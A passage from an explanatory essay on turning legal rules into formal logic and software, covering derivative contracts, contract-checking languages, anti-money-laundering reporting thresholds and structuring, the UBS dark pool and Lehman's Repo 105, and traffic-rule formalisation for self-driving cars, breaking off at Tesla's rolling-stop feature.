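Line 3 comes from a condition on every payment, which lets a party withhold payment while an event of default, or a potential one, affects the other party. An overdue payment is a potential event of default from the start, because it needs only notice and the passage of time to become an actual one. The bank may therefore stop paying before it gives notice.

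Suppose the company misses the payment due on Wednesday 24 March 2027 and the bank gives notice on Thursday. Good Friday and Easter Monday are bank holidays in London, so the company has until the end of Tuesday 30 March to pay. If the relevant place were New York, where banks open on Good Friday, it would have only until Friday. According to Mondaq's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement*, the older 1992 form allows three business days, which in London would end on Thursday 1 April. The software therefore needs a calendar, a place and the version of the contract. It also needs an exception for payments that have become illegal, for example under new sanctions, because failing to make them does not count as this kind of default.

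The deontic operators don't fully capture the clause. In *Lomas v Firth Rixson* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held that the condition in line 3 only suspends the duty to pay, for as long as the default lasts. "Not O(B pays A)" is true both of a suspended duty and of one that never existed, so the formulas leave open whether the bank owes the skipped payments once the company has paid. In line 4, P means only that the bank breaks no duty by setting a date. It omits the bank's ability to change what both parties owe by setting one, which lawyers call a power.

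### Two contract languages and their checkers

Researchers have designed languages for contracts with these features in mind. CL, which Cristian Prisacariu and Gerardo Schneider introduced in 2007, applies O, P and F to actions. The encoder can attach to each duty the consequences of breaking it, so contrary-to-duty obligations don't have to be separate premises. In CL, the example would read roughly "after notice, O(pay); failing that, P(terminate)".

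A checker called CLAN, which Stephen Fenech, Gordon Pace and Schneider presented in 2009, works out which duties, permissions and prohibitions apply after each possible sequence of actions. It then searches for conflicts, such as an action that is both obligatory and forbidden, or two obligatory actions that nobody can perform together. If it finds none, no sequence of the modelled actions can lead to such a conflict. They tried it on a short contract between an airline and the firm that runs its check-in desks. CL has no clock, so whoever encodes a contract has to turn a deadline such as "two hours before the flight" into the name of an event, and CL could not calculate the Easter deadline.

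Symboleo, a later language from the University of Ottawa, has dates and treats powers as a separate category. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) describes a specification as a template with blanks for the parties, quantities and deadlines. The template lists obligations and powers in an "if-then" form. An obligation can also be suspended and later resume, which is what the court described in *Lomas*.

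Symboleo's checker translates the specification for a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events the model allows. A user might ask whether a seller could ever be required to deliver after the buyer has terminated the contract. The checker either confirms that this cannot happen or prints a sequence in which it does. The answer holds only for the formulas and the range of values tested. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) reports that people have used Symboleo for several types of supply-chain contract, and that even a partly automated method needs a person to translate the basic template by hand.

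Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues describe a tool for checking longer documents, specifically agreements for the sale of a company, in *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Legal Contracts using ContractCheck* (2022). A user rebuilds the contract from ready-made blocks, and a solver either finds a way to satisfy all the constraints or returns a set of constraints that conflict. They chose this type of contract partly because it relies little on legal rules outside its own text. The Master Agreement is less self-contained, since insolvency law can override its terms.

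### The party that chooses to wait

A common objection to self-executing contracts is that they remove useful discretion. ISDA and Linklaters illustrate this with the right to terminate. When the company in the example defaults, the bank may prefer to wait, perhaps because the company is a good client and a computer fault caused the default. A program that terminated the trades as soon as line 2 became true would remove that option. Clack and McGonagle add a smaller case, in which a bank waives a little late interest for a favoured client.

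Waiting isn't always lenient, though. If the trades were worth £4 million to the company, the bank would have to pay £3.7 million on termination, but if it waits, it can stop its own payments and keep the money. Parties that had traded with the investment bank Lehman Brothers did this after it collapsed in 2008. The Court of Appeal accepted it in *Lomas*, but a New York bankruptcy court refused to excuse a party that had stopped paying without terminating. Automatic termination would have helped Lehman's creditors in such cases, so whether the discretion is useful depends partly on whose money is at stake.

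The printed form already lets parties give up this discretion. If they choose "Automatic Early Termination" in the Schedule, certain insolvency events end all trades at once, without notice. The market has made a similar change to credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults. ISDA's 2003 definitions required a party to give notice to trigger the payment. Under the 2014 definitions, a committee judges whether the borrower has defaulted, once for the whole market, and its finding often triggers the payment automatically.

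For contracts that keep the discretion, ISDA and Linklaters reply that software can automate the payments and leave the decisions to people. The software would alert the bank to a default and wait for an electronic instruction before carrying out some of the consequences. Clack and McGonagle recommend the same approach, with a menu of prepared actions for the bank to choose from. They are wary of programming each party's response in advance, because both parties have to approve the code and a company close to default could exploit what it knew about how the bank would respond.

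This reply works well for termination, since the bank can decide at any time while the default continues, but less well for suspended payments. The bank's next payment falls due whether or not anyone has answered the alert, and the software must either send the money or hold it back. If nobody is watching, as may happen at night or on a weekend, whoever configured the software has already made that decision for the bank.

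### When the code and the text disagree

Suppose the bank's software uses a calendar that omits Good Friday and ends the trades on Saturday 27 March, three days before the company's time runs out. The legal result depends on what the parties agreed about the code. In what ISDA and Linklaters call the external model, the code only performs a contract written in ordinary language. The text prevails, so the company was not in default. In the internal model, the code is itself a term of the contract, so the parties may have agreed to the calendar without Good Friday.

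In November 2021, the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, concluded in *Smart contracts* that existing law in England and Wales can support such contracts. A court interpreting a term written in code would ask what it means to a "reasonable coder", according to Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says*. A reasonable coder might well see the missing holiday as a mistake, but a court would reach that view long after the software had ended the trades. This is presumably why the Commission also encouraged parties to provide for such uncertainties beforehand.

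### The Common Domain Model in use

The industry's main shared encoding is the Common Domain Model (CDM), a machine-readable and executable model of financial products, trades and the events that affect them. ISDA developed it, and FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, now hosts it. FINOS's *From Standards to Impact*, published in 2025, reports that JPMorganChase uses the model in its main system for reporting trades to regulators, and that Japan Exchange Group runs it alongside an existing system. Several institutions also use it to manage collateral, the assets that parties hand over as security.

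The model covers the contracts themselves less fully. ISDA began adding legal agreements in 2019, starting with collateral documents. According to ISDA's *Expanding Legal Agreement Coverage in the CDM*, it only recently extended the model to amendments and to umbrella agreements, in which an investment manager signs for many funds at once. The model can record which options the parties chose in a Schedule, such as Automatic Early Termination, but people still have to make any good-faith valuation themselves.

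Negotiated wording has to be standardised before software can treat it as a choice among options. For a library of collateral terms, ISDA analysed more than 50,000 sample clauses and sorted them by business outcome into just over 210 variants. Two clauses with the same outcome get the same label even if their wording differs. This suits a payments system, but a court deciding an unforeseen case would start from the wording.

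FINOS released version 7 of the model in July 2026, with more than 130 upgrades and development releases, according to A-Team Insight's *FINOS Puts Common Domain Model (CDM) 7 into Production*. FINOS, which promotes the model, reports growing use, but the trade press is less positive. In November, Jheeta (2026) wrote in *The CDM is useful, so why aren’t more people using it?* that the model has struggled with adoption since it began, although its contributors hope that AI and new uses will help. Jheeta had reported in October that the model also depends on a niche programming language, and that JP Morgan has made contributions to the language that could widen its use.

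## Trading rules and reporting thresholds in finance

Many of the duties that banks and trading venues owe to regulators and to each other consist of little more than an amount, a date and a form to fill in, so they are unusually easy to write as formulas. Finance also has well-documented cases of people who followed a rule exactly but defeated its purpose.

### Reporting large transactions

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic* (2010), drew on this law for a simplified duty:

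always, if customer c makes transaction t for amount a, and a is more than the threshold, then eventually within 5 days the bank reports t

The formula contains no subjective predicates, and a bank's own records can supply every fact needed to evaluate it. On artificial data, the monitor processed each step of the log in less than 30 milliseconds on average.

US law requires two kinds of report. A bank must report large cash transactions within 15 days, whether or not anything looks wrong. It must separately report activity it suspects is criminal, which takes judgment. The paper uses one predicate, "report", for both and defines it as reporting a transaction as suspicious.

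A second formula concerns customers with a suspicious transaction in the past 30 days. The bank must report anything else they do within two days:

always, if c makes transaction t, and within the last 30 days c made a transaction t′ that the bank reported within 5 days, then eventually within 2 days the bank reports t

"Within the last 30 days" includes the present moment, so t can serve as t′. As a result, a bank that reports a new customer's large transfer on the fourth day satisfies the first formula but violates the second, even though the customer has no earlier transactions. The English policy doesn't have this consequence.

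The second formula can also impose a duty too late for the bank to fulfil it. Suppose a customer makes one transfer on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the bank reports Monday's transfer on Saturday. The formula then requires the bank to have reported Tuesday's transfer by Thursday, two days before it had classed anything as suspicious. The English policy doesn't say whether a transaction can be suspicious before somebody reports it, but the formula implies that it can be.

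Real logs also have gaps, for instance when a branch's computer loses its connection. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, designed a monitor that handles such gaps. One of their example rules forbids a customer who moves $2,000 or more from making another transaction for three days. If messages from those days are missing, the monitor treats the facts as unknown, as the HIPAA audit algorithm does, and updates its answer if the messages arrive late.

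The 2010 logic could not add up several transactions. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) added sums, so that a formula could express a limit of $10,000 on a customer's withdrawals in 31 days. The simplest version of such a formula can undercount, because it counts identical entries once. If Bob withdraws $9 and $3 on one day and another $3 three days later, it gives a total of $12 instead of $15. Attaching a time to each withdrawal fixes this example, but two equal withdrawals with the same time still count as one, which matters if a bank's log records only dates.

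### What a checker found in a trading venue's rules

Trading venues have more complicated rules because they must decide which of thousands of orders to match first. An order by the US securities regulator (SEC, 2015) describes how the Swiss bank UBS ran a dark pool, a private venue that does not display its orders. UBS settled the case for about $14 million without admitting or denying the findings.

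Rule 612 barred venues from accepting orders priced in fractions of a cent for stocks worth $1 or more. It was meant to stop traders from jumping the queue by offering a trivial amount more. UBS nevertheless offered an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which set a price at the best available bid plus a percentage of the gap between bid and offer. If the bid was $50.00 and the offer was $50.02, a buyer who chose 10% would bid $50.002 and go ahead of everyone waiting at $50.00, for an extra $2 per thousand shares.

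Checking this would not have required advanced software, because UBS told the SEC in a filing that the venue accepted only whole-penny orders, while its user manual gave $50.002 as an example price.

Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, used the UBS affair to demonstrate Imandra, their company's verification program. Imandra tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input, and prints a counterexample if it finds one. The case study was an entry in a competition that UBS ran and their company won (Basar, 2015, *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning*). Without access to UBS's code, Ignatovich and Passmore wrote an 800-line model of the venue from its public filing of June 2015, four years after UBS withdrew PrimaryPegPlus, and set out four properties to check.

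| Property | Requirement | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| No sub-penny orders | After the venue has processed all messages, no order in its book has a fractional price | Formula only |
| No hidden restrictions | If two situations agree on every restriction in the filing, either both lead to a trade or neither does | Formula only |
| Consistent ranking | If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C | Counterexample |
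| Priority | Of two otherwise similar orders, the one with at least as good a price trades first | Counterexample |

Imandra found a counterexample to the ranking within two seconds, using three orders at the same price. Order 1 is an ordinary order, while orders 2 and 3 are conditional indications, which express an interest that the sender still has to confirm. Order 1 ranks above order 2 because ordinary orders rank above indications that arrive at the same time. Order 2 ranks above order 3 because it is larger. But order 1 does not rank above order 3, which arrived earlier, so no sorted list can be consistent with all three results.

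This finding is useful for understanding the filing, but perhaps not the venue. The sentence that ranks indications by size describes the order in which UBS invites their senders to confirm, so the conflict would disappear if UBS kept a separate list for invitations. Ignatovich and Passmore acknowledge that the filing is ambiguous and that their model may differ from what UBS intended. The counterexample on priority is even weaker, because it comes from a setting that clients can choose for their own orders.

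The property on hidden restrictions is the closest to the SEC's complaint about fairness. UBS had let users of its own trading algorithms avoid trades with market makers and high-frequency traders, and had not told its other customers about this option. Like data minimisation, the property compares pairs of runs. But a model built from a filing contains only the restrictions in that filing. If Ignatovich and Passmore had modelled UBS's earlier filings, which left out the restriction, their model would have passed. They would have needed the code to find the restriction, or tests of the live system that happened to vary the type of customer.

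The order also faulted UBS for conduct outside order matching. UBS promoted PrimaryPegPlus mainly to market makers and high-frequency traders, and never disclosed it to about eight of its roughly 35 existing subscribers. One employee cut the instructions for it from an email to a potential subscriber, partly because of an old business dispute. UBS also gave 103 employees, mostly IT staff, access they didn't need to confidential orders. An SEC official said in a press release that the pool "was not a level playing field for all customers". A venue could match every order according to its published rules and still fit that description if it disclosed those rules to only some customers.

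*Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2019) presents a formal framework for matching buyers and sellers on exchanges, developed independently of Imandra's makers. Passmore (2024) still presents the UBS case, with properties derived from European and American trading rules. It is less clear whether such a proof satisfies a regulator. Aesthetic Integration, the company behind Imandra, complained that financial regulators demand "sufficient testing" but have never defined it.

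### Reporting rules as shared code

Each bank normally pays its own staff to interpret the same reporting rules. The Bank of England estimated in 2020 that reporting cost British banks between £2 billion and £4.5 billion a year. An obvious way to save money would be to write each rule as code once and let every bank run it.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England tried this at a two-week workshop in November 2017, where participants turned a small reporting rule into code that could fetch the figures from a bank's data. A pilot with several large banks followed in 2018, covering reports on mortgages and on capital. These prototypes showed that the method could work for a few reports, but left open harder questions, such as who would pay to make banks' databases compatible and who would be liable for a mistake in the shared code. The two authorities then moved to a broader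 programme on data collection, whose first projects revised individual reports.

ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting, which covers derivatives trades and builds on the Common Domain Model, has gone further in practice. Members agree on how to read each reporting rule, and ISDA publishes that reading as code. Firms first used it in December 2022, for revised US rules, and ISDA has since extended it to the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia and Singapore, among others. The EU rules list 203 fields, so even a small difference in interpretation can produce many mismatched reports.

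Large banks use the code, which shows that it can handle real volumes of trades, but not how often its reports are right. The repositories that receive the reports check whether the fields are complete and consistent. In the EU, they also compare the reports that the two parties to a trade file separately. If both parties run the same code, their reports will match even where the code misinterprets the rule, so the comparison is much less useful for finding errors. However, a regulator that spots the mistake can have it corrected in one place.

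Language models might write such code more cheaply. *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 361 regulations for companies listed on the Beijing Stock Exchange. Experts divided the text into 1,159 units, each with a subject, a condition and a constraint, and prepared 307 programming tasks from the units that a computer could check. They left out extremely ambiguous rules for which no expert legal opinion was available. The scores therefore apply only to the part of the regulations that a computer could check.

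Most of the tasks (215) required a model to fill in only one or two missing lines. On the 58 that required a whole program, Qwen3-8B, a small model that is now well behind the best, succeeded on fewer than 1% of first attempts when given only the raw text. With one worked example and the experts' division into units, it reached about 35%. Adding written reasoning that led from the rule to the code raised this to about 60%. The score rose as people did more of the interpretation, though stronger models would score higher in all three cases.

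Some mistakes looked harmless in the code. One rule concerned bonus shares, which a company gives to its existing shareholders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, wrote code that checked for any change in the company's total capital instead. This proxy also picks up companies that have only sold new shares.

### Staying below $10,000

All the programs so far can go wrong because somebody encoded the rule badly. A threshold is also weak because people who know it can arrange their affairs around it. Suppose someone has $45,000 in cash and doesn't want the Treasury to know about it, while a café owner deposits $900 of takings on each of 25 days. The table shows when a $10,000 threshold triggers a report, depending on what the software adds up.

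| Deposits | Each deposit alone | Total per day | Total per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 at once | Report | Report | Report |
| Five of $9,000 on one day | No report | Report | Report |
| Five of $9,000 on five days | No report | No report | Report |
| The café's 25 of $900 | No report | No report | Report |

The Bank Secrecy Act formula from 2010 checks each deposit separately, so it misses the second row. American regulations combine deposits made on the same day if the bank knows they are for the same person. A formula with sums can do the same if the log records more than the date. Otherwise it would count the five equal deposits as one deposit of $9,000.

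Adding up the amounts over 30 days catches the third row but also the café, and banks already file about 20 million reports on large cash transactions a year. A lower threshold would have the same drawback. It is impossible to tell an innocent shopkeeper from a patient criminal by the amounts alone, because the difference is in why each chose those amounts.

Some courts had held that customers who split their deposits committed no crime, because the duty to report fell on the bank. In 1986 Congress therefore prohibited "structuring", which means breaking up transactions for the purpose of evading the report. The offense depends on the customer's purpose, and it can apply even when the money comes from a legal source.

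The Supreme Court considered the new crime in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from playing blackjack and returned with $100,000 in cash to pay part of the debt. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, and it sent an employee with him to local banks. Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report such transactions, so he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000, each from a different bank.

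He clearly meant to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only those who violated it "willfully", and the Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people may have innocent reasons to keep deposits small, such as fear of burglars or a tax audit. The dissenters replied that anyone who goes to such trouble to avoid a report can hardly think it innocent.

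Later the same year, Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade a report, but not that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. A bank's software can supply evidence of that intent, such as a run of $9,900 deposits, but a court has to decide what the evidence proves.

### Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a similar method on a much larger scale. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, described it in his 2010 report. The method relied on repos, in which a bank sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. Because a repo works like a loan, accountants normally record it as one, and the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet.

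American accounting rules made an exception if the seller gave up effective control of the securities. Part of the test was whether the seller received enough cash to be sure of buying replacements if the other party failed to return them. For every $100 of cash, Lehman handed over securities worth about $102 in an ordinary repo and $105 in a "Repo 105". Lehman reasoned that $100 was too little to replace $105 worth of securities, so it had given up control of them and could record a sale.

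Lehman did this shortly before the end of each quarter and used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed money and took the securities back. Investors watched its leverage, the ratio of net assets to equity. In the second quarter of 2008, the transactions lowered its net assets by about $50 billion, from roughly $378 billion to $328 billion. Lehman had about $27 billion of equity, so this lowered its leverage from 13.9 to 12.1.

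No American law firm would confirm that these were true sales, so Lehman got an opinion under English law and passed the transactions through its London subsidiary. Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had applied the accounting rule correctly. He found enough evidence to sue senior officers for misleading investors even if it had, because Lehman never disclosed what it was doing.

A formal specification of the rule would have approved every transaction in which the cash fell short by the required amount. A reliable checker would have helped Lehman by confirming that 5% was enough. Accounting standard-setters removed this part of the test in 2011.

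### Whether broader standards would help

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan named this behaviour creative compliance in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). A creative complier reads a rule closely and designs a transaction that falls just outside its wording. Unlike someone who breaks the rule and hopes nobody notices, the complier argues that the rule permits the transaction. McBarnet and Whelan argue that precise rules encourage this because readers can see exactly what to avoid.

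British companies kept debt off their accounts by using the legal definition of a subsidiary. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts, and the law counted a company as a subsidiary if the parent held more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. Lawyers therefore set up companies in which the parent held exactly half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had extra votes. This gave the parent control without requiring it to include the company's debts in its accounts.

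Legislators can respond with a standard. Britain changed its definition in 1989 to include companies over which the parent exercises a dominant influence in practice, and a 1994 accounting standard required companies to report the substance of their transactions. Such standards make loopholes harder to design because they set no exact line for a company to stay just short of. But McBarnet and Whelan doubted that they would stay broad. Companies and auditors ask what "dominant influence" means, and regulators issue guidance, which gives companies new lines to work around.

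Lehman's case partly supports both views. American law already required company accounts to present the business fairly, but this broad duty did not deter Lehman, which had a detailed rule to point to. The duty did give the examiner grounds for a claim, which the detailed rule might not have done. By then Lehman had collapsed, so the duty could at best help its investors recover some of their money.

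Standards can also harm people who aren't trying to evade anything. The structuring law depends on the owner's purpose, but the tax authority could seize an account on probable cause, before a court had judged that purpose. A US Treasury inspector general examined a sample of these seizures in 2017 and found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten cases where the evidence showed its source. Some small-business owners had kept deposits below $10,000 because a bank clerk had suggested it would save paperwork. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that the owner had structured to hide another crime. The change gave some certainty back to shopkeepers, but also to people who split deposits of lawful money to hide it from the Treasury.

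Britain adopted a general rule against tax abuse in 2013 and wrote it narrowly to try to limit the risk to ordinary tax planning. The rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and an independent panel gives its opinion on them. Ordinary planning is therefore fairly safe, but so are schemes that a few sensible people would defend.

In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the law professor Kenneth Bamberger examined how firms used software to meet broad duties to manage their own risks. Regulators had increasingly imposed such duties, trusting firms to use judgment. But the programmers had to choose what to measure and where to set the limits, and managers who saw only a score or a green light could not tell that anyone had made a choice. Bamberger argued that the software gives more weight to risks that are easy to quantify, and that its users trust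 it too much. When a legislator replaces a rule with a standard, firms may therefore turn the standard back into a rule that no public body has debated.

The duty to report suspicious activity is a standard that covers suspected structuring, so it should catch the deposits that the $10,000 rule misses. But bank staff cannot read millions of transactions a day, so software selects the ones they see. It might flag any account with three cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in a week, which would miss deposits of $7,900. An unpublished limit like this is harder to evade than a statutory one, though a customer can discover it by trial and error or from an employee.

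Bamberger wanted regulators to examine the assumptions in such software as well as its results. The TD Bank case supports him. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its controls against money laundering. According to the Justice Department, it had left whole categories of payment out of its automated monitoring, and 92% of its transactions by volume went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Because the duty was broad, prosecutors could punish the bank for these gaps, but for those six years the software had determined which transactions anyone reviewed.

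## Traffic law for self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to apply the law to its own next move many times a second, usually before anyone can check the decision, whereas a bank's monitoring software looks for breaches after they have happened. Traffic law suits this use better than most law. It is fairly short, changes slowly and rarely depends on anyone's state of mind, because strangers meeting at a junction need rules they can apply at a glance. But its drafters wrote it for people, who already understand signals such as a police officer's raised hand.

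### From "sufficient distance" to metres

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Germany and many other countries have ratified, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) quotes nearly the same rule from the German road traffic code, under which drivers must, "as a rule", keep "a sufficient distance".

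Neither text gives a number. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), get one from mechanics. A car that brakes steadily needs a distance of (speed)² / (2 × braking) to stop, and before that it travels on at full speed while its driver reacts. The following car is safe if it would stop behind the point where the car ahead stops:

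safe distance = (own speed)² / (2 × own braking) − (speed ahead)² / (2 × braking ahead) + own speed × reaction time

Suppose both cars are doing 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the following car can brake at 10 m/s² and the car ahead at 10.5 m/s², and that the following car reacts in 0.3 seconds. The following car then travels 9 metres before it starts braking and another 45 metres before it stops, while the car ahead stops in 42.9 metres. The safe distance is the difference, just over 11 metres.

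This distance is very short. At that speed, Germany fines drivers who leave less than 27 metres, and a person who follows at 11 metres faces a one-month driving ban. Much of the difference comes from the reaction time. Esterle and colleagues use one second, which gives 32 metres. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds can perhaps follow more closely than a person just as safely, but the traffic code doesn't distinguish between them, so the encoder has done so by choosing a reaction time. The word "stops" also needs interpreting. If it covers a car that stops dead against an obstacle, the formula's middle term disappears and the safe distance becomes 54 metres.

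The formula works only if the vehicle ahead brakes at least as hard as the one behind, which Maierhofer and colleagues assume. Suppose the car is approaching a truck that is doing 72 km/h and can brake at only 4 m/s². The truck would need 50 metres to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of 4 metres. With that gap, the car would hit the truck while both were still moving, and it would need 13.6 metres to avoid the collision.

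Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues had already dealt with such cases in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They used Isabelle, the proof program that Lawniczak later used for the AI Act, to prove that their checker accepts a gap exactly when no collision would follow. The proof assumes that each vehicle's braking power is known. A real car has to estimate the braking power of the vehicle ahead, which Esterle and colleagues note may change with the road surface.

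### When another car cuts in

Another driver can pull into the gap and leave the following car too close through no fault of its own. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore add an exception, in metric temporal logic:

always, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it has not begun to cut in within the last 3 seconds, then the distance to it is greater than the safe distance

Suppose a van moves in 6 metres ahead of a car, with both travelling at 108 km/h. Two seconds later the gap is 8 metres and the car is not in breach, but it will be if the gap is still 8 metres after four seconds.

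Maierhofer and colleagues also wrote each rule in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. In that version, the car must recover the safe distance within the time limit. The formula only suspends the duty for three seconds, so a car can speed up towards the van, then brake hard, and still satisfy it. The words "as a rule" in the German code allow further exceptions, but the formula includes only this one.

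Researchers still use this encoding. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model chooses a car's manoeuvres, and a separate program checks them against the safe-distance rule. Putting the rule in the model's prompt instead would have left the model to interpret it.

### Overtaking, merging and stopping

Rizaldi and colleagues, including robot-law researchers at Würzburg, encoded the German rule on overtaking. A driver who pulls out must not endanger anyone behind, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. German courts allow the overtaking driver to make others slow down if those others can do so safely. The team therefore translated not endangering anyone as keeping a safe distance from the cars behind in the fast lane, and not obstructing as keeping a safe distance from the overtaken car.

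They encoded "as soon as possible" as a requirement to start returning exactly when the gap is large enough. In a simulation, a car steered by existing control software failed this test but passed a weaker one, which allowed it to return only when the gap was large enough. The weaker formula drops the duty to return, because a car that never leaves the fast lane satisfies it. Esterle and colleagues also chose the weaker reading. A time limit of a few seconds would have kept some of the duty, but the encoder would have had to invent the limit.

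Esterle and colleagues encoded rules for roads with separate carriageways. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion and added the exceptions to the premise. The code requires a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking, and they applied to cars the minimum difference of 10 km/h that a court had set for trucks. They chose other numbers themselves, defining the dense traffic in which drivers may pass on the right as at least eight vehicles within 20 metres.

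Esterle and colleagues also exposed a conflict in the traffic code. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way over cars joining it, but where a lane ends, cars from the two lanes must take turns, in a "zipper merge". The code doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first, and after a collision courts often divide the blame. The team encoded the zipper merge and left the right of way for later, so their formulas don't conflict.

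*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) encodes junction rules on traffic lights, priority and stop signs. The German code requires a driver to stop at a stop sign but sets no minimum time. In the paper's formula, a car may cross the line only if it has stood still less than a metre from it for three seconds. A driver who stops for two seconds breaks the encoded rule, as does one who stops 1.5 metres short, waits, and then drives on. The paper omits pedestrians, cyclists, buses, obstructed views and signals from police officers.

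### What recorded drivers did

All these researchers except Rizaldi and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings of real traffic.

| Recording | Encoded rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German motorways, over 2,500 vehicles | Safe distance | 63% of vehicles complied |
| German motorways | Speed limits | 78% of vehicles complied |
| German motorways | All eight rules tested | 37% of vehicles complied |
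| German merging road | Safe distance | Broken about 8% of the time |
| Chinese merging road | Safe distance | Broken about 4% of the time |
| Both merging roads | Safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes | Broken in about one lane change in four |
| Both merging roads | Zipper merge | Broken by about 1% of vehicles in Germany and over 2% in China |
| Two German junctions | Stop sign | About 90% of vehicles complied |

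The stop-sign result mostly reflects real violations by drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues found that many rolled slowly over the line, which breaks the law under any reading. But some had stopped on the line or just after it, and a police officer might have let them go. The true compliance rate is also well below 90%, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule.

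The motorway figure of 63% is harder to interpret. The formula begins with "always", so a vehicle counts as a violator if it is too close for even a moment, whereas German courts tend to overlook brief lapses. A car doing 126 km/h that comes up behind one doing 108 km/h must keep a gap of 29 metres, even if its driver is about to pull out and overtake. The encoding is too strict on these points. But it also assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which no human driver can rely on, so some of the drivers counted as compliant were probably too close. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the recordings don't show which is larger.

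Esterle and colleagues used their recordings to correct their predicates, reasoning that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean a mistake in the formula. This is a sensible way to find gross errors, but not to choose between a formula that gives a rate of 8% and one that gives 4%. An encoder who kept adjusting the numbers until most drivers passed would end up describing how people drive rather than what the law requires. The Chinese results don't measure lawbreaking either, since the drivers there were not subject to the German code. Programmers in an experiment on automated speeding tickets found that even a speed limit leaves the encoder with choices to make.

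### Danger, hindrance and common sense

In 2017 the Dutch researcher Henry Prakken examined which parts of Dutch traffic law would be hard for a self-driving car. He was least worried about conflicts between rules, because the Dutch regulations settle most of them by giving one rule priority. Temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override all signs and rules. An officer can therefore order a car to stop on a junction that drivers must otherwise keep clear. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court settled a conflict that the regulations had left open by ruling that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way even where the ordinary rules would give them priority.

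Defeasible rules can express such rankings. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes an earlier system that used them for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Its designers simulated overtaking manoeuvres and asked experts to interpret the results.

Prakken was more concerned about exceptions that no legislator has listed. If a stationary vehicle blocks a lane that drivers may not leave, and nothing is coming the other way, most people would drive around it. Dutch law also has a general principle that can excuse a driver who carefully passes a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Someone encoding the law can add these two exceptions, but not the ones that nobody has foreseen. Prakken concluded that legal rules should guide a car's behaviour without fully determining it.

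The hardest provision in his analysis is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or hinder others on the road. It applies to dangerous conduct that no specific rule covers, and it overrides the specific rules when following them would be dangerous. Anyone encoding the law therefore has to add "unless this would cause danger or hindrance" to each of the other formulas.

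What counts as danger depends partly on local knowledge. Dutch law makes drivers almost always liable when they injure a cyclist, so they have to expect cyclists' mistakes. In one case the court remarked that people in Amsterdam quite often cycle in the dark without lights.

Prakken suggested that manufacturers and governments could work out a policy that reliably keeps a car within the meaning of a vague term, so that designers don't need the term's full meaning. This works well for many terms. If a car always stays 60 metres behind the next one, its designers don't need to work out the shortest lawful distance. But it works badly for Article 5, because a car that slows down to avoid endangering anyone may hinder the traffic behind it. In California, Google limited its cars to 25 mph for safety, and police stopped one that was doing 24 mph on a road with a limit of 35, with a long queue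 behind it.

### Tesla's rolling stops

A self-driving car can break the law because its software lacks a rule, because the encoded rule is wrong, or because the car fails to recognise that a correct rule applies. Tesla's "rolling stop", for example, is a wrong rule that Tesla encoded on purpose.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Tesla released a function in October 2020 that let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every side without stopping. Only a limited group of drivers testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software received it. Hill (2022) reports that the car could roll through at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held, including that it had detected no pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

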